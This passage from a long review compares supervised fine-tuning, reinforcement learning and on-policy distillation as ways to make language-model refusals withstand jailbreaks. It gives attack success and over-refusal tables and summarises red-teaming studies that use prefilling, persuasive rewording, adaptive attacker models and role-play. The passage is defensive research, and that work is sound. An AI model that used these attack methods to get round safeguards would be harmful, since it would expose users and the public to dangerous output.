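| PPO (RL) | 98.4 | 46.0 | 99.2 | 12.3 |
| SAVeR² (SFT, then RL) | 98.4 | 77.9 | 100.0 | 76.3 |

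All the RL models gave safe replies to jailbreaks more often than the SFT model. But AlphaAlign's reasoning scored worse than the original model's, and the scores of the two standard algorithms varied widely. Sun and colleagues' method, which rewards the safety assessment as well as the answer, did far better. Without the assessment reward, the smaller model's combined score for safe reasoning and answers fell from 78.0 to 52.1, and its rate of safe replies to jailbreaks fell from 98.4% to 89.6%.

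RL seems to reliably improve the parts of a reply that the reward scores, but it may or may not improve the rest. Knowing that a model was trained with RL is therefore not enough to predict how far into a reply its refusal training reaches. The table is limited evidence because Sun and colleagues were comparing their own method with its rivals, and the training data differed between methods. They also don't give over-refusal rates for AlphaAlign, PPO or GRPO, so some of the safe replies could reflect excessive caution.

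### Measuring SFT and RL token by token

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would compare matched SFT and RL copies of one base model token by token. *AlphaAlign* trains a base model with RL and no SFT, but doesn't measure the resulting model's divergence. Sun and colleagues found high divergence throughout the reply after RL, but their model had first gone through SFT on 100 prompts, and they don't describe a matching result for SFT alone.

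*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing SFT with RL, but its on-policy method is not RL. The teacher was a frozen copy of a small Qwen model, instructed to refuse harmful requests. One student learned from this teacher by on-policy distillation, without seeing the instruction. Another learned by SFT from safe replies that the original model had written under a refusal instruction.

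The researchers first compared the teacher with the original model on replies that the original model had written to 500 harmful requests. The two models differed most over the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30. Even with an instruction to refuse, the teacher provided little correction later in the reply. A student trained by such a teacher therefore gets most of its correction at the beginning of the reply, although it receives feedback on every token.

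After training, the on-policy student closely matched the teacher in this early window, while the SFT student still differed from it throughout the reply. Fu and colleagues conclude that on-policy training concentrates its changes on the tokens that determine whether the model complies, while SFT spreads them over the whole reply. They also report that the on-policy models resisted adaptive jailbreaks better. If both claims are right, changing more of the reply doesn't always make refusal sturdier. But the experiment measured each student's distance from the teacher, not from the base model, so it doesn't show which student changed more at later tokens.

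How strongly training affects later parts of a reply can depend heavily on the details of the training, even within one approach. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely safety training made each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, a staged curriculum raised the average drop in log-probability from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical token went from about 27 times less likely than before safety training to about 8,000 times less likely. A comparison of SFT and RL would therefore need to match the training schedule as well as the data, because the effect of a different schedule could be mistaken for an effect of the method.

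## Exposure bias and training on the model's own replies

RL trains a model on replies it wrote itself, scored by a reward. Training on its own replies could make the model's refusals sturdier whatever the reward, because the model practices continuing from its own mistakes. If this practice is what makes RL refusals hold up, developers could get the same benefit without a reward by having a teacher correct replies the model writes.

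### Why small mistakes add up

Researchers first made this argument about imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings almost never show how to get back from the edge. The program makes a small error, drifts into a position that isn't in the recordings, makes a larger error there and eventually leaves the road.

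Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Say that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $J$ is the expected total cost. The learner $\hat\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

To see where the square comes from, suppose the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$. It may then face situations that the assumption about $\epsilon$ doesn't cover, so it may incur the maximum loss on all $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ onward. Summing over $t$ gives $\epsilon\,T(T+1)/2$, which is at most $T^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples this upper bound.

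In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then does the task itself, and the expert marks what the right action would have been in every situation the learner got into. These corrections join the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. For the best learner that this process produces,

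$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest that any learner of the given type could reach on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$.

The linear bound holds only if the expert can give the right action in any situation, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and each round has plenty of data. Mistakes must also be easy to undo. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Also, $\epsilon_N$ can be larger than $\epsilon$, because a learner may do worse in the messy situations it creates than in those from the recordings.

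### From steering to writing

SFT is a form of imitation learning in which the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. During training, the earlier tokens come from a reference reply, but when the model generates text, they come from the model itself. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch "exposure bias". Scheduled sampling, an early remedy from the same year, replaced some of the reference tokens in the model's input with the model's own during training. But the target was still the next token of the reference reply, which might no longer fit what the model had just written.

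On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger, because the teacher corrects the model on text the model generated. Fu and colleagues note that this reduces the exposure bias of SFT. RL also trains on the model's own text, but it doesn't provide the right next token. The model has to sample a good continuation by chance before it can get a reward for it.

The bounds don't automatically apply to refusal. They describe the worst case, and a language model is trained on text far more varied than the roads used to train a steering program. A base model also recovers from many odd beginnings without special training. The argument is strongest for situations missing from the training data. Ordinary refusal data, for example, lack replies that start to help and then stop.

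### A reply that slips

Suppose a reply is always in one of two states, refusing or complying. It starts out refusing, and at each token it slips into complying with probability 0.001. If it can never return, the share of 300-token replies that have slipped by the end is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

Now give the model a 5% chance per token of returning to refusal. The share of replies that are complying settles where as many slip as return, at

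$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.05} \approx 0.02$$

The model is equally likely to make a first mistake in both cases, so measuring how often it does would show no difference.

| | Never returns | Returns with 5% chance per token |
|---|---|---|
| Complying at token 300 | 26% | 2% |
| Average number of complying tokens in a 300-token reply | 41 | 5.5 |
| Average number of complying tokens in a 600-token reply | 149 | 11 |

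Doubling the length multiplies the harmful text by 3.6 without recovery and by 2.1 with recovery, close to the quadratic and linear growth in the two bounds. The linear formula also gives roughly the right amount of harmful text. If the chance of returning is 5% per token, a slip lasts 20 tokens on average, and the formula gives $20 \times 300 \times 0.001 = 6$ harmful tokens.

Recovery doesn't prevent the initial slip, so about 26% of the 300-token replies still contain some harmful text. Whether that matters depends on the request. Twenty tokens from a long set of instructions for getting into a neighbor's email may be useless, but a leaked password is useful even on its own.

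### When somebody else chooses the opening

In the example, the model enters the complying state through its own random mistakes, but an attacker who can write the start of the reply can put it there directly. If the model cannot recover, every such reply stays harmful. If it has a 5% chance per token of returning to refusal, it is complying in about 36% of these replies after 20 tokens and 2.5% after 100. Recovery would therefore also protect against openings written by an attacker, but only if the model has learned to recover from openings of that kind.

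Training on the model's own replies may not teach it to recover from a harmful opening, because such openings become rare in the samples, as Qi and colleagues argued about RLHF. If one reply in 10,000 opens harmfully, a run with 48,000 sampled replies contains about five harmful openings, and RL can reward a recovery only if at least one of those five replies switches to a refusal.

The DAgger bound has the same limit. It covers only the situations that the learner itself gets into, so it gives no guarantee for a situation that an adversary picks.

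A model is more likely to begin a harmful reply before SFT or under a successful jailbreak, so on-policy training should help most if it starts early or uses disguised prompts that still elicit harmful replies.

### Teaching a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training teaches a model to treat such a disguised request the way it already treats the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions. In the version that works on outputs, the model first refuses the plain request for help with the neighbor's email. SFT then trains it to give the same refusal when the request is wrapped in a story. Earlier work had used this method against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. The other version trains the model's internal activity on the last part of the disguised prompt to match its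 activity on the same words in the plain prompt, without using any replies.

The team trained each model only on requests it refused when plain but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the output version cut the attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, the rate was 5.7% after training with the output version and 38.1% after training with the internal version. However, the model trained with the output version answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the internal version. Developers would normally add training examples to discourage over-refusal, but the team did not.

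They also tried DPO on the same prompts, training the model to prefer its own reply to the plain request over its harmful reply to the disguised one. DPO often lowered the attack success rate as much as SFT did, or more, but led to more over-refusal.

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead of its own. If resistance to jailbreaks depends on which model wrote the refusals, this should have weakened it, but it didn't do so consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash even answered more of one set of harmless prompts after training on the older refusals than after training on its own. It did score lower on a test of general knowledge. Between two such closely related models, the source of the refusals seems to affect general ability more than resistance to jailbreaks.

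None of this tests exposure bias, though. The model writes its refusals once, before training starts, in answer to the plain request. During training it sees only correct beginnings, as in ordinary SFT.

### Consistency training on fresh replies

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this part. The model sees the disguised request $\tilde x$ and writes a new reply $y$ at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_T$, sees the plain request $x$ and grades each token of that reply. Training lowers

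$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Suppose the model opens its reply to the disguised email request with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.8. The frozen copy, given the plain request, assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.001, so the penalty is about 6.7. If both then assign the next word of the instructions a probability near 0.9, the penalty for that word is close to zero.

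The training set had 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with a jailbreak based on a role or a scenario. The team made sure that the jailbreaks for over 90% of the requests worked on the models before training, so the models at first wrote harmful replies to most of the training prompts, which the frozen copy could correct. The comparison method was the SFT version that Irpan and colleagues had used.

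The test set had 100 other requests. Fixed attacks used one ready-made jailbreak per request. For the adaptive attack, the team trained a separate language model with RL to write jailbreaks against each finished model in turn. It practiced on 15 of the test requests, and the team then tried it on 83 others. For each of these it had eight sessions with up to five attempts each, and one success was enough. These are the attack success rates:

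| Attack and training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (%) | Qwen3, 8 billion (%) | gpt-oss, 20 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no extra training | 31.6 | 37.8 | 36.2 |
| Fixed, SFT | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, on-policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive, no extra training | 95 | 100 | 94 |
| Adaptive, SFT | 16.9 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive, on-policy | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Against fixed attacks, the two methods did about equally well. The adaptive attack broke 14 and 10 of the 83 requests on the Qwen models trained with SFT, and none and one on those trained on-policy. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The paper is inconsistent about the SFT result. The abstract implies an average attack success rate of 13%, the introduction gives 87%, which looks like the share of attacks that failed, and the results text gives 5%. The rates in the table average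 9.6%.)

On gpt-oss, SFT reached zero by damaging the model so badly that it could no longer give useful help, harmful or otherwise. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after SFT, but only to 88.4% after on-policy training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell sharply under both methods, from 80.8% to 57.4% after SFT and to 59.2% after on-policy training.

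### What else changed besides the sampling

The gap on the Qwen models is the best evidence so far that on-policy training makes refusal harder to break. But Han and colleagues changed other things besides the source of the replies, so on-policy training may not account for the whole gap.

On-policy training used far more data than SFT. SFT used one refusal per request, repeated five times for the smaller Qwen model. For that model, on-policy training sampled eight replies to each request on each of 18 passes, or 14,400 replies in all. It sampled 9,600 for the larger Qwen model and only 1,500 for gpt-oss, where it had no advantage against the adaptive attack. Nobody has checked whether the gap between the methods would shrink with equal numbers of replies, as it did in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments. SFT also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain some of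 the damage to general abilities.

A different experiment in the same paper makes the data explanation less convincing. The team trained models to mention a relevant danger without being asked, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for a toddler. SFT used three replies per prompt, while on-policy training used three for one model and one for the other two. On-policy training still did better on two of the three models and equally well on the third. The result concerns safety warnings rather than refusals under attack, but it shows that on-policy training can outperform SFT without using more replies.

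The loss changed as well. SFT raises the probability of a reference refusal, while the on-policy version directly penalizes tokens that the frozen copy finds unlikely. This is closer to RL than it may seem. Take the RLHF objective, use the frozen copy with the disguised prompt as the reference model, set $\beta$ to 1 and give each reply the reward

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid \tilde x)}$$

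After two terms cancel, the objective is to make the trained model's replies to $\tilde x$ match the frozen copy's replies to $x$. A refusal with probability 0.9 after the plain request and 0.2 after the disguised one gets a reward of 1.5, while a set of instructions with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.6, respectively, gets −4.1. On-policy consistency training is a kind of RL in which the reward comes entirely from the model's own earlier behavior. It needs no human preferences or safety classifier, but it can't teach the model to refuse a request that the frozen copy would help with when asked plainly.

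Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with RLHF, DPO or RL with a safety reward, so the experiment can't show whether an outside reward would have added anything.

### A teacher that has orders to refuse

Fu and colleagues' method, on-policy self-distillation for safety (OPSA), uses a teacher instructed to refuse. They compared it with SFT on the same prompts, and neither method used replies written by people or other models.

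In the token-by-token measurements, the teacher's corrections clustered on particular words as well as on the first few positions. The teacher differed most from the original model on openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks that often introduce a structured answer, such as the word "Title". SFT made several of the openers less likely but barely changed the likelihood of many of the formatting marks, so an SFT student that avoids "Sure" may still begin a harmful reply with a headline. The on-policy student matched the teacher on both openers and formatting marks.

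Five reasoning models gave harmful replies to ordinary test requests 4.7 percentage points less often on average after on-policy training than after SFT, and refused harmless requests 2.9 points less often. The results varied widely between models. For the largest Qwen model, harmful replies rose slightly, from 1.1% to 1.9%, and for a mid-sized one, over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

Results under attack depended on the type of attack. These are attack success rates averaged over the five models:

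| Attack | Original (%) | SFT on own replies (%) | On-policy (%) | Models on which on-policy did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 36.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 5, with one tie |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 47.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model | 42.8 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 2 of 5 |

On-policy training clearly helped against prefilling, the attack most relevant to exposure bias, probably because these models had not yet learned to refuse reliably. Before training, the smallest Qwen model gave harmful replies to 83% of the HarmBench requests, so the teacher had many harmful openings to correct. A model that already refused nearly every request would have produced few such openings.

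Against the other attacks, the average differences are small or favor SFT. But on-policy training can still give some protection that an average doesn't show. For the largest Qwen model, the average success rate per attempt was only about 1% after either kind of training, yet at least one of the human-written jailbreaks worked for 90.6% of the requests after SFT and for 61.6% after on-policy training.

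Differences in the training prompts may explain why on-policy training made so much difference against an adaptive attacker in Han and colleagues' experiment but none on average in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Han and colleagues trained on jailbreaks from the same family as those their attacker later wrote, and gave the attacker some of the training jailbreaks as examples. Fu and colleagues trained on a general mixture of plain and disguised requests. On-policy training may therefore protect mainly against attacks that resemble the training prompts.

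The teacher matters more than the sampling. Fu and colleagues tried several refusal instructions and recorded how often each one turned the original model's unsafe replies into safe ones. With an instruction that did so for 11% of requests, the smallest Qwen student still gave harmful replies to 73% of the HarmBench requests after on-policy training. With one that did so for 77.5%, the share was 5%. The students wrote their own replies in both cases. (The team measured the instructions on HarmBench requests, so the result for this test set may flatter the method a little.)

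### When the teacher can't rescue the reply

DAgger assumes an expert who knows the right action in any situation. A language model instructed to refuse doesn't meet this assumption, because it too tends to continue the text already written. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having the student begin a reply to a harmful request, having the teacher finish it, and counting how often the result was safe. The more the student had written, the less often the completed reply was safe. Before training, fewer than 75% of replies were safe when the student had written the first 256 tokens. If the teacher grades such a reply to the end, the student learns from judgments that its own earlier text has influenced.

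Their remedy is to cut the student's replies short and allow longer ones only once the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them. After 50 training steps, the student was starting its replies safely enough for the limit to rise from 128 tokens to 1,024. Because many of the teacher's corrections concern style, the method also trains only on tokens where the teacher turns toward refusal ("But", "Wait"), starts to examine the user's intent, or names a risk. For the smallest Qwen model, that leaves about 7 tokens per reply out of several hundred.

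After plain on-policy self-distillation, this model had an attack success rate of 26.0% on 250 jailbreaks. Limiting the length lowered the rate to 22.8%, selecting tokens lowered it to 17.6%, and doing both lowered it to 12.0%. Over-refusal stayed about the same. All four versions learned from the student's own replies, so the choice of which tokens to correct made a large difference by itself.

On-policy training can also make a model easier to break. In one test, an automated search used the model's internals to find text that would make it comply when added to a harmful request. The original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 21 of 100 harmful requests. SFT on its own replies lowered this to 12%, while OPSA raised it to 37%. The attack targeted the very start of the output, before the model could begin its reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't explain the increase, and it comes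 from a single run on one model. Still, it goes against the idea that training a model on its own replies makes refusal harder to break under every attack.

### How much comes from sampling and how much from reward

One way to separate the two is to change only who writes the replies. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with SFT in *Conditional misalignment*, though not for refusal. They trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so, and then checked whether the models behaved badly on unrelated questions. With the training instruction still in place during testing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's. The prompts, the number of replies and the loss were the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did better when trained on its own replies, but Qwen3-32B didn't. Who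 writes the replies can therefore have a sizable effect on how training spreads to other behavior, though not in every model.

Liu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a step-by-step comparison for refusal. They trained the same three reasoning models in several ways, including SFT on the model's own earlier replies and SFT on STAR-1's examples of safety reasoning. They also used on-policy self-distillation, which samples new replies during training but uses no outside reward, and RL with GRPO, where the reward came from a safety classifier or, for harmless prompts, another language model. Each table cell gives the attack success rate on the 250 jailbreaks, then the average over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless prompts.

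| Training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters (%) | Qwen3, 4 billion (%) | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 48.8 / 0.2 | 42.4 / 1.2 | 53.2 / 1.4 |
| SFT on own earlier replies | 32.8 / 2.6 | 8.4 / 2.8 | 32.0 / 4.2 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 26.0 / 6.8 | 11.6 / 4.0 | 31.6 / 5.4 |
| RL with a safety reward (GRPO) | 22.4 / 13.4 | 4.4 / 7.4 | 27.6 / 8.2 |
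| SFT on STAR-1 | 18.4 / 22.8 | 13.2 / 13.2 | 12.8 / 29.2 |

Replacing the model's old replies with fresh ones lowered the attack success rate by 6.8 points on one model, raised it by 3.2 on another and hardly changed it on the third. Replacing the teacher with a reward lowered the rate by a further 3.6 to 7.2 points. With 250 prompts, only the largest of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

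These results may overstate the effect of the reward, because the safety classifier that rewarded the RL models also scored the test. Over-refusal also rose by about 3 to 7 points when the reward replaced the teacher, which suggests that some of the added safety is general caution. The table may also understate the benefit of training on the model's own replies, because SFT had about 20 times as much data as on-policy self-distillation.

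On this evidence, fresh sampling accounts for little of RL's supposed advantage against jailbreaks in general, perhaps a point or two on average. It accounts for more of the advantage against prefilling, provided that training begins while the model still generates harmful openings itself. The reward may add around five points, with some increase in over-refusal. Changing the SFT data can have a larger effect than either. Switching from the model's own replies to STAR-1 moved the attack success rate by 14 and 19 points on two of the models, and by 5 points in the opposite direction on the third. Sampling has a better record of protecting other abilities, as Shenfeld and colleagues found outside safety. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the on-policy models scored 3 points higher than the SFT models on reasoning and programming tests.

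## What released models and training stages show

The belief that SFT teaches weak refusals predates the experiments designed to test it and comes largely from attacks on finished chat models, some trained with RLHF and others only with SFT. These models also differ in pretraining, safety data and the source of their training replies, so a gap in how easily their refusals break may have little to do with the training method. Comparing the same model at different stages of training removes some of these differences.

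### Early attacks on RLHF models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of how well RLHF models resist human attackers. The Anthropic team had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from four kinds of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters).

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt and no safety measures.
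- The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies at every turn, and a preference model picked the two least harmful ones to show.
- The RLHF model trained with the same preference model as its reward.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, 7,871 of them on RLHF models. They rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the worst reply in each conversation.

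RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the preference model's score, while the other three kinds of model did not. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds. The score also favors RLHF, because Anthropic trained those models to maximize it. Each RLHF model learned from a preference model of its own size, so the trend may partly reflect better rewards from larger preference models.

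Rejection sampling did best overall, and only the largest RLHF model matched its score. It achieved this without any change to the weights of the model writing the replies. Suppose that model gives a harmful reply 80% of the time, and the preference model always ranks safe replies above harmful ones. Both replies shown are then safe if at least two of the 16 are, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^{16} - 16 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{15} \approx 0.86$$

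A good judge of replies can therefore provide a lot of protection without RL. Part of rejection sampling's lead may come from excessive caution, though, because the team noticed that the method tended to produce evasive replies.

None of the four models had learned from written refusals. The study is decent evidence that a harmlessness reward works better than a prompt, but it can't show that RL works better than SFT. A model trained with SFT on the replies that the preference model selected would have been an informative addition.

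The ratings were also noisy. When three other people rated a sample of the conversations, agreement among all the raters was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic's researchers also got harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

### Why Vicuna looked weak

In March 2023, the research group LMSYS released Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), warned that the developers had not done enough to make the model safe.

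Later tests supported this. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected 50 jailbreak attempts from real conversations and tried them on six models. They counted an attempt as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply as harmful. The attempts succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna and 74% on Alpaca, both trained only with SFT. The other four models had been through preference training, and the attempts succeeded 34% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 18% on Claude 2 and 16% on Llama 2 Chat.

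Mazeika and colleagues tested many more models on 400 harmful text requests in 2024. The table below shows results for some of these models. The last column is the unweighted average of the success rates of 15 attacks. Some attacks search automatically for text to add to the request, some use another language model to rewrite it, and one uses jailbreaks written by people.

| Model | Safety training | Plain requests (%) | Average of 15 attacks (%) |
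|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | RLHF and repeated attacks by people | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion | The same | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | SFT on ChatGPT's replies, no added safety data | 24.3 | 44.0 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | The same | 19.8 | 40.9 |
| Baichuan 2, 7 billion | RL with a harmlessness reward, attacks by people | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion | The same | 19.3 | 44.6 |
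| OpenChat 3.5, December 2023 version | None | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Starling, 7 billion | RL with a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | None; SFT and DPO for helpfulness | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| R2D2, 7 billion | Training on refusals under automated attack | 14.2 | 19.2 |

A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text and count as successes only if the model reproduces it, which lowers all the success rates. On Zephyr, the average attack succeeded less often than asking directly, so the model had little refusal to break.

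The Vicuna models in the table started from the same pretrained Llama 2 models as Llama 2 Chat, so pretraining can't explain why attacks worked about five times as often on Vicuna. Size doesn't explain it either. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model succeeded 10.9% of the time on average, slightly more often than on the smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within any model family. Their finding also counts against treating the trend in Anthropic's early study as a general rule.

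But the two developers did very different things after pretraining. Meta had people attack its models over several rounds and trained the models on what they found. It also trained a safety reward model on roughly a million human preference labels. LMSYS added no safety data. Any refusals in Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. LMSYS also removed some conversations it considered inappropriate, which may have taken out some of those refusals. The gap between the models therefore shows what a large safety effort can achieve, but not how much RL contributed.

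Some of Llama 2 Chat's advantage also comes from refusing too much, as its results on XSTest showed. When Zheng and colleagues asked several models to sort user messages by the kind of rule each message broke, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored zero because it refused to classify almost all of them.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

Even without added safety data, Vicuna refused most plainly worded harmful requests. It is an awkward example of SFT because it learned to refuse from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

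In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation data, mostly ChatGPT's replies. Models trained on more of this data gave less toxic replies to a standard set of provocative prompts, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does.

Factual knowledge didn't transfer in the same way. Training on general ChatGPT conversations lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions from 17 to 10, while training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions raised it to 22. Imitation seems to work well for style and for tasks that the data cover. A stock refusal is mostly style, so it should be easy to copy. Recognizing a disguised harmful request is harder, and shared conversations may contain few examples.

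Mazeika and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, with some of the same attacks, so their results allow a rough comparison of teacher and student.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 (%) | Vicuna, 13 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| Prompts from an attacker model, without feedback | 24.8 | 23.2 |
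| Persuasive rewording | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| Rewriting that explores several versions at once | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 24.5 | 40.0 |

Vicuna comes close to its teacher model, GPT-3.5, even though it learned to refuse by accident. The only large gap is on jailbreaks written by people. These circulated widely online, and OpenAI may have trained later versions of GPT-3.5 against them. Results for the November 2023 version fit this explanation. Human-written jailbreaks worked on it only 2.8% of the time, but it complied with 33.0% of plain harmful requests, more than the June version did.

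The comparison isn't exact, because Vicuna learned from whichever versions of ChatGPT users had talked to. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation produces much more brittle refusals than RL does. Vicuna was not far weaker than ChatGPT on rewritten requests, which it should have been if SFT on ChatGPT's refusals had taught it only the surface of the behavior.

As in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, though, the replies that made SFT work came from a model that had already been through RL.

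### RL models that did no better

RL itself does not seem to make refusal hard to break, since not every model trained with a harmlessness reward does well in the table. Baichuan 2 was trained with such a reward, and its developers also filtered its pretraining data and had people attack it during training. Yet it does no better overall than Vicuna, whose developers did none of this.

The 13-billion-parameter versions are especially useful to compare because they complied with plain requests almost equally often, 19.3% of the time for Baichuan and 19.8% for Vicuna. Attacks worked slightly more often on Baichuan, the RL model (44.6% against 40.9%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if RL made refusals harder to break. Among the smaller versions, Baichuan did better both on plain requests and under attack. The models have different pretraining, so this is weak evidence that the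 methods are equal, but it shows that RL with a harmlessness reward doesn't guarantee sturdy refusals.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues made Starling by training OpenChat 3.5 with RL, using a reward model that had learned from GPT-4's rankings of replies, according to their model card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* reported that, according to the developers, the RL training mainly made the model more helpful and safer.

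Starling had a higher attack success rate than OpenChat on 15 of the 16 tests, including plain requests, where the rates were 57.0% for Starling and 46.0% for OpenChat. A reward that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness can teach a model to comply more if the rankings favor helpful replies often enough. Some of the gap could also come from an update to OpenChat, because Mazeika and colleagues tested the December 2023 version, while Starling was trained from the original November version.

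Zephyr is a clearer example of the effect of preference training without safety data. Its developers used SFT and then DPO to make it more helpful, but did not train it to avoid harmful replies. It complied with 65.8% of plain requests, the highest rate in the table. Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model and also had no specific safety training, complied with 46.3%.

### Adding safety rewards to an SFT model

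A model called Beaver had a reward designed specifically for safety. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from Alpaca, which had learned from 52,000 instruction examples, and put it through three rounds of RL. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one model to predict each. RL maximized the first while keeping the second within a limit:

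$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward for helpfulness, $C$ is a cost that is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. During training, the weight on harmlessness rises when the model breaks the limit and falls when it doesn't, so nobody has to choose a fixed balance between the two goals.

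As training progressed, the model learned to handle most of the safety prompts, so from the second round on, researchers attacked it and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. The later rounds therefore changed the training prompts as well as the model, which makes RL hard to compare with SFT. An SFT model trained once on the original prompts would not have seen the added ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, put 24,250 questions to Beaver and five other models and had GPT-3.5 rate the safety of the replies from 0 to 100. Alpaca scored 56.7, Vicuna 77.7, Beaver 77.5 and Llama 2 Chat 86.9. Beaver's lead of about 21 points over Alpaca isn't exactly the effect of RL, because the Alpaca tested here had a newer base model, which should have helped Alpaca if anything. RL with good safety data seems to have worked well here,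 but it only brought Beaver level with Vicuna, which was trained to imitate ChatGPT.

Beaver did look better in longer conversations. In a second test, an attacker model talked with each target for five rounds, and the researchers counted how often the target's replies became much less safe from one round to the next. This happened less often with Beaver and Llama 2 Chat than with the models that had no safety-specific RL, including Vicuna. RL could plausibly help in such conversations because the model's earlier replies become part of its later input.

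But both sturdier models had also trained on prompts from people attacking them, and Vicuna hadn't. The judge in this test was trained partly on preference data released by the group that built Beaver, so it may have favored the kind of reply Beaver had learned to give. The researchers suspected that differences in the alignment data explained why the models did well on different kinds of harm.

### Strong refusals without a reward

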